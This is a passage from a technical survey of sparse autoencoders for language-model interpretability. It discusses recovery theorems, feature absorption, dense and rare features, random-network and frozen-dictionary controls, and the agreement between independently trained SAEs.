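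The theorem is hard to apply mainly because it requires at least about n/pˢ atoms. To respond reliably to a feature whatever the other s − 1 features are, a random initial direction must be unusually well aligned with it, which has probability roughly pˢ. Since the theorem also requires p to be below about n^(−2/s), the SAE needs at least about n³ atoms, or a billion for 1,000 features. For 4,096 features with 40 active, the formula gives about 10⁷⁸ atoms, although the theorem isn't meant for such large s.

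In practice, far fewer atoms can be enough. Chen and colleagues created data with 128 features in 42 dimensions, where half the activations had three active features and half had 20. They tested group bias adaptation, an extended version of the algorithm that assigns different target frequencies to different groups of atoms. With 8,192 atoms, it recovered all the features to within about 26 degrees. TopK recovered 98 per cent with 20 atoms per activation, but only 24 per cent with 30. The average number of active features was 11.5, so TopK can also fail when it activates too many atoms. Group bias adaptation recovered only 4 per cent when its target frequencies were badly chosen.

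Chen and colleagues also trained SAEs with about 66,000 atoms on activations from real models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, group bias adaptation matched TopK's balance between reconstruction and sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, its absorption score was 0.004, compared with 0.016 to 0.136 for six other SAE designs (lower is better). Tied weights may contribute to the low score. In the dog example, a tied encoder with a₁ as its weight computes the same value for border collies as for other dogs, so it can't switch the dog atom off for border collies alone. But the theorem doesn't explain the result, because it assumes random supports, in which no feature occurs only together with another. Classifiers using only a few atoms detected concepts no better with this method than with the other designs.

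### Wrong codes from the right dictionary

Even if training finds the right dictionary, the codes may be wrong. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at an ICLR workshop in April 2026, derives upper and lower bounds on the error in the codes. The upper bound depends on the dictionary's coherence and the number of active features.

If a ReLU encoder uses the correct atoms as its weights, a simple bound of this kind limits the error in each coefficient to kμ times the largest true coefficient, where k is the number of active atoms and μ is the coherence. For a random dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions with 40 active, that limit is about 7.6 times the largest coefficient. The bound is vacuous in this case, because an encoder that always returned zero would be off by at most the largest coefficient.

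The lower bound concerns instability when an SAE encodes its own output. The idea also has a simple version. Let ẑ be the SAE's code for a noiseless activation Dz, and let ẑ′ be the code it computes for its own reconstruction Dẑ. If decoding and encoding increase the distance between two codes by at most a factor L, then

‖ẑ − z‖ ≥ ‖ẑ′ − ẑ‖ / L

A user can compute the right-hand side without knowing the true code. For a ReLU encoder, L is at most the largest factor by which the matrix WD can lengthen a vector. If the dictionary is correct, there is no noise, and the two codes differ, then the first code must be wrong.

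However, agreement between the codes does not prove that they are correct. For the red, green and blue atoms at 120 degrees, a tied encoder turned red 1 and green 0.4 into red 0.8 alone. Decoding and re-encoding this code gives red 0.8 again, so it passes the test even though it omits green and understates red. An SAE that reconstructs an activation exactly always passes, because it encodes the same activation twice.

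The paper adds a training penalty for such differences and reports better codes on synthetic and real datasets. The penalty may make an SAE more accurate, but a low value does not certify that the SAE has recovered the true features.

### Why the results are compatible

The positive theorems exclude the patterns of co-occurrence that make wrong atoms useful. If only one feature is active at a time, the activation (1, 1) never occurs and a merged atom has no advantage. In the model by Chen and colleagues, features can occur together, but any particular pair rarely does. With three of 384 features active, the probability that a particular feature is active given that another one is active is about 0.5 per cent, compared with 89 per cent in the merging example.

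| Result | Conditions | Conclusion | Can a user test the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, general case | Tied weights, no penalty, overlapping atoms form opposite pairs or polygons | Codes can shrink or vanish | The arrangement of the true atoms needs ground truth |
| Cui and colleagues, extreme sparsity | At most one active feature, no positive overlaps | The true atoms minimise the loss and give correct codes | Data can refute the limit on active features |
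| *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* | Features combine linearly with positive coefficients | Wrong atoms can lower the loss unless events have a suitable structure | The structure of the events needs ground truth |
| Tang and colleagues | On average far fewer than one active feature | Zero loss doesn't guarantee recovery, and wrong partial minima are common | Data can refute the sparsity condition |
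| Chen and colleagues | Random atoms and supports, few active features, a very wide SAE | Training finds every true atom | Target frequencies are known, but the rest needs ground truth |
| *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* | Correct dictionary | Codes can still be wrong | The correctness of the dictionary needs ground truth |

Experiments confirm that sparsity matters. In *Complete or Sparse* (2026), dictionary learning without labels reached an MCC, the correlation score for recovered codes, of about 0.86 when one feature was active, but the score fell noticeably as more became active. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that SAEs recover small dictionaries well, but recovery drops sharply as dictionaries grow and some features become much rarer than others. The paper suggests that this may explain why earlier synthetic studies disagreed. Even when the SAEs recovered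 most atoms, their codes remained inaccurate. Computing a separate sparse code for each activation made the codes more accurate.

Without knowing the dictionary, a user could test the assumption that each activation has only one active feature. If it holds, every activation is a multiple of some atom, apart from noise. After scaling to length one, the activations would form one tight cluster per feature, so activations scattered widely between clusters would refute the assumption.

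Random supports are harder to confirm, because the SAE's codes may not show which features actually occur together. In the absorption example, "dog" and "border collie" both occur on every border collie, but the SAE's atoms for them are never active together. Labelled data could show that the two concepts occur together. If the network represents both as features and "dog" is active on every border collie, their supports are not independent, and the theorem by Chen and colleagues does not apply to that network.

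## How far language model activations meet the assumptions (2024 to 2026)

The recovery theorems assume sparse codes, atoms that overlap little, small or random noise, linear features and enough data. Nobody can observe a language model's true codes and features, so researchers measure the ones a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. These measurements can show that a learned dictionary fails a theorem's condition, but a dictionary that meets the condition may still be wrong.

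### How many atoms are active

The SAEs in recent studies use between about 30 and 320 atoms per token. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms on Qwen3-1.7B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. They aimed for an average of 80 or 160 active atoms. By the earlier rank argument, the linear programming tests can certify at most 25 active atoms for any dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, or 49 if the coefficients are non-negative. The tests therefore cannot certify recovery at the average sparsity of even the sparser SAE.

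The researchers chose these targets, so the numbers don't show how many features the network uses. If every activation had the same number of active features, the explained variance should rise until the SAE could use that many atoms, then level off. He et al. found that going from 80 to 160 atoms hardly changed the explained variance. But the model's predictions were generally better when the activation was replaced with the 160-atom reconstruction than with the 80-atom one, so the extra atoms carry information that the network uses. Two settings are too few to find the true number of active features, if there is a single number.

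### Atoms that are active on many tokens

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense atoms, which are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, in SAEs with 16,384 atoms for Gemma 2 2B. In the last layer, 21 dense atoms raise or lower the probability of words starting with a particular letter. These are a fifth of the layer's dense atoms, so it has about 105 in all. Those 105 make up less than 1 per cent of the dictionary, but together they add more than ten active atoms to the average token.

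Dense signals seem to be part of the network's activations rather than a mistake of SAE training. Sun and colleagues removed the space spanned by the dense atoms from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned almost no dense atoms. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary atoms did not have this effect. Some dense signals track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others affect how uncertain the model is about the next token. Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the dense atoms and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

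Dense features are a problem for identifiability even if they are real. Sparsity helps identify atoms because mixing them usually gives codes with more non-zero entries. If a group of features is active on every token, mixing them with each other leaves that number unchanged. The data can then determine the space the group spans, but sparsity does not single out the individual directions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their dense atoms may span the right space without matching the network's own directions. Dense features also violate the assumption in Chen and colleagues' theorem that all features are equally frequent.

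### Overlap between atoms

The dense atoms also tend to come in nearly opposite pairs. Sun and colleagues paired each atom with the one that gave the highest product of two cosine similarities, one between the encoder weights and one between the atoms themselves. For most atoms active on more than 30 per cent of tokens, this product was above 0.9, which requires both similarities to exceed 0.9 in absolute value. The highest products came from nearly opposite pairs rather than near-duplicates. The same pattern appeared in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

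If two atoms have a cosine similarity above 0.9, the whole dictionary has a coherence above 0.9, even if the other 16,000 atoms hardly overlap. The coherence theorem then covers only codes with a single active atom, and the RIP guarantee for ℓ₁ minimisation does not apply for any k.

A ReLU code cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two opposite atoms to represent one variable that takes both signs. A user could merge each pair into one atom with a signed coefficient and then recompute the coherence. Merging is harmless if the pair represents one variable, and if it represents two opposite features, no method can recover both anyway. This is only a partial remedy because it leaves near-duplicates in place, and Barez and colleagues list duplicated features among the failure modes of SAEs.

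The coherence theorem would be too weak even if features overlapped very little. *SynthSAEBench* uses a synthetic model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, adjusted to be as close to perpendicular as possible. The average feature still overlaps its nearest neighbour by about 0.15. At that level, the theorem covers at most three features active at once, but the synthetic model has 34 on average. The paper estimates that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

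### The part an SAE leaves unexplained

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a JumpReLU SAE with 73,728 atoms, 160 of them active, explained 85 per cent of the variance in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. This leaves an error about 0.39 times the length of a typical activation after subtracting the mean. If the true code also has 160 active atoms, nearly perpendicular to one another, and leaves an error of the same size, a typical coefficient is about 0.07 on the same scale. The worst-case guarantee of identification applies only to coefficients above 2ε, or 0.77, and at most one of the 160 can be that large.

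Independent random noise of this length would do far less harm, but Engels and colleagues found that much of the error is predictable. They also found that if a small SAE reconstructs a token badly, larger SAEs usually do too. The average error therefore understates ε for difficult text, and a wider dictionary may not help much there. Shrinkage alone does not seem to explain the predictable part of the error. The reconstructions were about 10 per cent shorter than the activations, but if shrinkage were the cause, the predicted error would point along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and it was only about 0.5.

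The evidence that the non-linear part of the error contains few ordinary features is weaker. The SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on this part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, not much more than the 54 per cent for an SAE trained on the linear part. They also found that adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so treating the non-linear part as random noise would ignore information that affects the output.

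The error also depends on the layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in the next few, and then gradually better. For the output of one early attention layer, the SAE with 65,000 atoms explained unusually little of the variance. A value of ε from one layer therefore can't serve as the limit for another.

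### Features that are not single directions

Engels and colleagues describe two findings that conflict with the strong linear representation hypothesis. In an earlier paper, a team led by Engels found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. Another group found that small recurrent networks have "onion-like" features that no linear subspace contains.

For example, suppose a variable can take any angle, and the network represents it as a point on a unit circle in some plane. With n evenly spaced atoms and only one active at a time, the largest error is sin(π/n). Keeping it below 0.05 takes 63 atoms, and neighbouring atoms then have an inner product of 0.995. Four atoms at right angles would represent every point exactly, using at most two at a time. But if all angles are equally common, rotating the four atoms together within the plane gives an equally good dictionary, so the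 data determine the plane but no single correct set of atoms.

Engels and colleagues also report evidence for linear features. A linear probe on an activation predicts the activation's squared length almost perfectly, as expected if the activation is a sum of many nearly perpendicular features, each either absent or present with a fixed strength c. The squared length is then about the sum of the active features' c² values, which a linear probe can compute if it can detect which features are active. However, a circular feature that is always active with the same radius would also be consistent with this result, because it adds a constant to the squared length.

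A direction's meaning may also change from one text to another. Sun and colleagues found pairs of opposite dense atoms in the middle layers that seem to represent whatever topics the current text is about. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered the model's output along such directions and asked a language model which atom's examples the steered text resembled. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the answer was unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these atoms have a fixed but very abstract meaning. If they don't, a user could recover the direction exactly and still not know what it represents in the next text.

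### How many tokens a rare feature needs

Suppose that activations have a length of about 1 and that a feature has a coefficient of 0.1 whenever it is active. Someone who knows which tokens contain the feature can average their activations, after subtracting the overall mean. The feature adds 0.1 in the same direction every time. The rest of each activation has a length of about 1, and if it points in unrelated directions, it averages out to a length of about 1/√n over n tokens. The angle θ between the average and the feature is then given by

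tan θ = 10/√n

It takes about 950 occurrences to get within 18 degrees. For a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, that means 950 million tokens.

The sizes of real training sets vary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used 20 million activations from Pythia-70M. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used 100 million tokens for their main experiments, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 500 million. The formula gives these angles:

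| How often the feature occurs | 20 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tokens | 4° | 2° | 1° |
| Once in 100,000 tokens | 35° | 18° | 8° |
| Once in a million tokens | 66° | 45° | 24° |
| Once in 10 million tokens | 82° | 72° | 55° |

A better method could first subtract the features already identified. If this leaves a remainder of length 0.39, as in the Gemma example, about 140 occurrences are enough to estimate the feature's direction to within 18 degrees. However, an SAE's training data doesn't label which tokens contain the feature. Rare features also tend to cluster. For example, the name of a small town may occur 50 times in one article and nowhere else. The rest of the activation will then be similar each time and won't average out.

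Learning such a feature barely lowers the SAE's training loss. If the feature has a coefficient of 0.1 and occurs once in a million tokens, an atom for it lowers the average squared error by at most one part in 100 million. An atom that is active on one token in 1,000 can lower the average by the same amount while removing only a thousandth as much error on each of those tokens.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on synthetic data whose features ranged in frequency from about once in 300,000 samples to once in 16. Although the SAEs had as many atoms as there were features, TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. There is similar evidence from a real model. According to Engels and colleagues, the researchers who trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet could predict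 from the frequency of a concept, such as a chemical element, city, animal or food, whether an SAE would learn an atom for it.

### SAEs trained on random networks

If an evaluation score measures whether an SAE has found what a network learned, it should be low for a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and computed automated interpretability scores for 100 atoms from each SAE.

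For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Reconstruction was often similar too. A further control, which gave every token fresh random numbers as input, scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models did noticeably worse than the trained ones.

These results do not show that the SAEs failed to recover features. If a layer's input is a sparse sum x = Dz + e, multiplying it by a random matrix R gives

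Rx = (RD)z + Re

Applying a linear map to a sparse sum gives another sparse sum, with the same code and a different dictionary. Heap and colleagues suggest that the input may already have a sparse structure, which a random network preserves or even strengthens. An SAE could then correctly recover features of the text from a network that computes nothing useful with them. Even a certificate of correct recovery would therefore not show that the network had learned the features.

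Heap and colleagues did find one difference between atoms from trained and random networks: how widely each atom's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In random networks it stayed low, because most atoms responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that SAEs may well find learned features in trained models, but that average interpretability scores are not enough to show it. They also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

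### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead keeps the trained language model and makes part of the SAE random. One version fixes the dictionary at its random starting values and trains only the encoder. Another fixes the encoder weights and trains the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, each atom can move up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction during training.

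The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B. The explained variance is for JumpReLU SAEs with 160 active atoms. The editing score is for BatchTopK SAEs, which apply TopK to a whole batch of activations at once. This score measures whether changing the code can alter one fact without affecting others, for example by changing the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its output for the language Parisians speak as French.

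| SAE | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen dictionary | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAE also nearly matched the fully trained one on automated interpretability (0.88 against 0.90). In some settings, even the fully frozen dictionary did as well as the trained one at classification from a single atom.

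If a soft-frozen dictionary's 73,728 starting directions are uniformly random in 2,304 dimensions, the one nearest to a given feature is typically about 85 degrees away. After moving by at most 37 degrees, it is still at least 48 degrees away. Such a dictionary is unlikely to contain the right atom for any particular feature, but it scores almost as well as a fully trained one, so these scores can't certify that a dictionary is correct. The paper also used SAEs whose starting directions followed the distribution of the activations, and the angles may be smaller for those.

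The fully frozen dictionary is a stricter control because its atoms can't adapt. It leaves 42 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 15 per cent for the trained SAE, so the learned directions describe the activations better than random ones. The paper presents its results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. It suggests that a design that clearly beat these baselines would provide better evidence of real features.

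SAE developers often point to practical uses. He et al. found atoms that were active when Qwen3 models refused a harmful request, and they could steer the models towards refusing by strengthening such atoms. The atoms therefore affect the models' behaviour, which is enough for some purposes. But the soft-frozen SAEs also allowed successful edits, so an atom can be useful for steering without being one of the network's own features.

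### Synthetic models with known features

*SynthSAEBench* is meant as a minimum test for SAE designs. Its activations are exact sums of known feature directions, so the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction, and the paper argues that a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. Many of the features form hierarchies, such as "border collie" under "dog", and some are correlated. Each SAE has 4,096 atoms for the 16,384 features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer atoms than the model has features.

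None of the designs achieved perfect scores. The Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, matched the true features best, but its reconstructions were relatively poor. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the errors, because even the rarest features, which are active about once in 2,000 samples, occur roughly 100,000 times in a training set of 200 million samples.

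Treating this as a minimum test assumes that real activations are at least as hard to decompose. *SynthSAEBench* supports that assumption by reproducing several patterns known from language models, such as the mismatch between reconstruction quality and atom quality. But its feature directions start out random, whereas training could arrange a real network's features so that they are easier to recover than the benchmark's. For example, features that often occur together might be nearly perpendicular, with overlap only between features that never occur together.

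Researchers can also use known features to test the evaluation scores themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs on the same synthetic data and checks whether scores designed for real models, such as sparse probing, rise and fall with the SAE's true quality. It measures that quality by how closely the atoms match the true directions and how accurately each atom detects its best-matching feature. An SAE with absorption can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

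## Agreement between training runs and a condition measured on data (2025 to 2026)

The true features of a language model are unknown, but researchers can train two SAEs from different random starting points and compare their dictionaries. Since 2025, several groups have done this and reached quite different conclusions about how well SAEs agree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) then proposed a version of the RIP that users can estimate from data, and proved that SAEs that satisfy it and some further conditions must nearly agree.

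### Two measures of agreement

An SAE's atoms have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing their atoms. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 atoms on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the atoms twice, once by direction and once by encoder weights, and counted an atom as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their atoms. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the atoms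 in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some unshared atoms have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other SAE, which pointed in an almost unrelated direction, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable atoms that another run finds.

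Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, concluding in *Position* that good training choices can make SAEs consistent. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms, ignoring the encoder weights. TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M reached an average of about 0.80.

The average similarity hides a minority of atoms that have no real counterpart. An average of 0.80 could mean that all the paired atoms are 37 degrees apart, or that three quarters of the pairs are identical and the rest are nearly unrelated, with a similarity of 0.2. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, 83 per cent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, while the others ranged down to 0.07. When a language model compared explanations of paired atoms on a scale from 1 to 10, the most similar group averaged 8.3 and the least similar 1.7.

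Song and colleagues tried a range of training settings and reported the ones with the highest agreement, so 0.80 reflects what is possible more than what is typical. Their SAEs had half as many atoms as Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows. It also fell when more atoms were active at once, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement among ReLU SAEs than among TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the most agreement among TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

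In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on GPT-2. They also used a threshold of 0.7, but applied it only to the atoms' directions. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, so the threshold alone need not give a low figure. Paulo and Belrose's stricter test of the encoder weights, larger dictionaries and choice of layer may all have contributed to their low figures.

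### Which atoms reappear

Most atoms in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call an atom stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. Unstable atoms were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

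Unstable atoms also matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a set of stable atoms from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, removed four times as many unstable atoms, more than enough to offset the unstable atoms' lower frequency. Removing the unstable atoms did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions.

Song and colleagues also found less agreement on rare atoms. Average similarity was 0.51 for atoms active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequently active group.

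Two runs can also find the same subspace but choose different atoms within it, as with the circular variable in the previous section, where the data determine a plane but not its axes. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the instability, because the unstable atoms of different runs occupy similar subspaces. In GPT-2, however, the effective rank of these subspaces, a measure of how many dimensions the atoms fill, is 59 to 65 per cent of the activation's 768 dimensions. A random direction would have about 60 per cent of its squared length in a subspace that large, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. Better evidence comes from a classifier that learned to recognise unstable atoms in one run and did almost as well on another.

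More data improves agreement long after it stops improving reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 per cent of the atoms matched it under a strict criterion. The share of matching atoms rose to 29 per cent with 50 million activations.

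Two runs on the same data also share its sampling error. If a rare feature occurs in only a few articles, the other content of those articles can tilt the learned atom in the same direction in both runs. Runs on separate samples of text would be a stricter test. Shared starting values can also create agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed, and they suspect this helped another group match atoms between layers.

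### Agreement and correctness

If two atoms each lie within an angle θ of the same true feature, they are at most 2θ apart. Two paired atoms 45 degrees apart therefore cannot both be within 22 degrees of one feature. When runs disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but the comparison does not show which.

Runs can find the true features and still agree poorly with each other. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on synthetic data with only 80 features. The average similarity was 0.95 between the features and their best-matching atoms, but only 0.77 between the atoms of different runs. The first score uses only the 80 best-matching atoms, while the second also counts the 80 surplus atoms, which can vary freely.

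In these experiments, agreement between runs was never much higher than agreement with the truth, so Song and colleagues treat it as a practical lower bound on agreement with the truth. The bound can fail if the wrong atoms give a lower loss than the true ones. In the absorption example, an SAE can learn a₁ for "dog" and the merged atom a₃ instead of a₂ for "border collie". Each activation then points exactly along one atom, so no other two-atom dictionary has a lower loss. Every perfectly trained run would learn a₁ and a₃, and the runs would agree completely, although the average similarity to the true features is only 0.85.

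Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree. They rely on Hillar and Sommer's theorem, whose spark condition holds if decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result always returns the original code. But O'Neill and colleagues proved that no one-pass encoder can recover every k-sparse code this way when there are more atoms than dimensions and k is at least 2.

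The encoder that Song and colleagues analyse, which uses the atoms as its weights, shows the contradiction. When the input is the sum of two atoms, the decoded output gives each atom a coefficient of 1 plus their inner product. This equals 1 only if the atoms are perpendicular, and 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, so the argument cannot explain the agreement between SAEs of that size.

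Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fixed share of the data eventually agrees with one trained on all of it. Their proof assumes that every minimum of the population loss has the same atoms and encoder weights, and that training finds such a minimum. In the dog example, the theorem would again predict agreement on a₁ and a₃.

### Restricting the RIP to observed supports

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between training runs, because nobody can measure agreement with the ground truth on a real model. They consider the codes as well as the dictionary, since two SAEs with the same atoms can still use them differently.

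Their first theorem shows how this can happen. Suppose a dictionary contains two perpendicular atoms and two other atoms in the same plane. Any point in the plane is a combination of either pair, so for any encoder there is another with the same reconstruction error but different supports. For k > 2, the proof adds k − 2 perpendicular atoms and puts every remaining atom in the k-dimensional space that the first k atoms span.

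The theorem proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. But with k = 40, it describes thousands of atoms confined to 40 dimensions, while trained dictionaries fill far more of the space. The alternative encoder can also be any continuous function, including one that an SAE could not compute. The theorem is therefore weaker than the paper's claim to show theoretically that SAEs are highly unstable.

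The full RIP would rule out such dictionaries, but it must hold for every combination of 2k atoms, which is NP-hard to check in general. Nelson and colleagues instead use an approximate RIP (aRIP), which covers only combinations that occur in the data. Each combination is a set S of at most 2k atoms, formed by the union of the supports of two independent inputs' codes. The aRIP requires the RIP inequality to hold, with a constant δ, for every S that has a positive probability and every vector that is non-zero only on S.

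The second theorem compares two SAEs trained on the same kind of data. Both must satisfy the aRIP with the same δ below 1 and reconstruct every activation to within ε. For each atom, there must be two observed supports that share that atom and no other. The codes on each support must also vary enough to fill a region of k-dimensional space.

Like Garfinkle and Hillar's proof, this one matches each support in the first SAE with a support in the second whose atoms span nearly the same space. If two supports in the first SAE share only atom i, the matching supports in the second also share exactly one atom, and that atom must lie close to atom i or its opposite. Very small angles between these spaces would weaken the bound, and the aRIP prevents them.

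The theorem concludes that, after reordering and sign changes, each atom in one SAE lies within 2ρ of its counterpart in the other, where

ρ = (1 + 2/α) × 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

The constant ζ measures how varied the codes are. It is a lower limit on the smallest singular value of a matrix made from k codes that share a support in both SAEs. The theorem applies only if ρ is at most √(1 − δ)/4. If no activation is longer than B, the two codes for the same activation differ by at most

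2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k ρ(B + ε)/(1 − δ)

The first term is the familiar bound for two codes in one dictionary, and the second allows for the difference between the dictionaries.

After a conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They found that their original condition on the variety of the codes was too weak and replaced it. The Lean proof confirms the two bounds but assumes some of the new condition's consequences without proving them.

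### Experiments with identifiable SAEs

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the k numbers with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so the SAE no longer needs two opposite atoms for a variable that takes both signs. The "identifiable SAE" (iSAE) adds a training penalty for violations of the aRIP. A third version also replaces the one-pass encoder with one that corrects its code in five steps modelled on iterative sparse coding.

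The first test of these designs used noiseless synthetic data with 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions, 40 of them active. The overlap between two codes was the number of atoms in both supports divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.11 between runs of the TopK SAE, 0.49 for both AbsTopK and the iSAE, and 0.997 with the multi-step encoder. The multi-step version also reduced the squared reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001. TopK was at a disadvantage here because about half of the true coefficients were negative.

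The results were different for Pythia-160M and for DINOv2, an image model. The SAEs again had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active:

| SAE | Squared error | aRIP estimate | Overlap of supports between runs | Average similarity of paired atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-160M, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
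| Pythia-160M, iSAE with multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| DINOv2, TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2, AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| DINOv2, iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2, iSAE with multi-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

On Pythia-160M, allowing negative coefficients raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.63, so two runs agreed on about 31 of the 40 active atoms instead of 23. Adding the aRIP penalty lowered the overlap to 0.53, although it raised the overlap on DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues also used orthogonal matching pursuit to compute codes from each run's dictionary. On Pythia-160M, the penalty raised the overlap between these codes from 0.40 to 0.47, but they still agreed less than the encoder's codes.

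The multi-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error on both models and the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that different runs get stuck in different solutions. Another possibility is that the stronger encoder uses overlap between atoms to improve the reconstruction, as SAEs with matching pursuit did in *SynthSAEBench*. A lower error does not by itself make the runs agree, even though the theorem's bounds shrink with the error.

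### Whether the estimate is a certificate

The aRIP estimate can't prove that the aRIP holds. For a union of 80 atoms, the inner products form an 80 × 80 matrix with 80 eigenvalues. δ is the largest distance of any eigenvalue from 1, but the estimate is the average squared distance. For the iSAE on Pythia-160M the estimate is 0.114, so the squared distances add up to about 9.1, and a single eigenvalue could be as much as 3 away from 1, while the theorem requires every distance to be below 1.

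For example, 80 atoms could all be perpendicular except for four pairs of identical atoms. Each pair has eigenvalues 0 and 2, so the estimate is 8/80, or 0.1. This is better than the iSAE's value, even though no method could tell the identical atoms apart. Only an estimate below about 0.0127 would rule out a zero eigenvalue.

The expected value for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions is 79/768, or about 0.103, so even a good random dictionary would fail this test. The SAEs trained on random synthetic features had values between 0.098 and 0.106, which confirms the scale of the published numbers. On average, the iSAE's dictionary for Pythia-160M is almost as well conditioned as a random one. The published figure is an average over many inputs, so a few unions could still be very badly conditioned.

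Computing the eigenvalues of each matrix avoids these problems and takes little time. For random atoms, the smallest eigenvalue is typically about 0.46. A user can also rule out a small δ by computing the coherence of the whole dictionary. Any two atoms in use occur together in some union, one from each input, so δ is at least their absolute inner product. The nearly opposite atoms that Sun and colleagues found in several SAEs would put δ above 0.9, but one such pair adds only about 0.02 to the estimate for its union.

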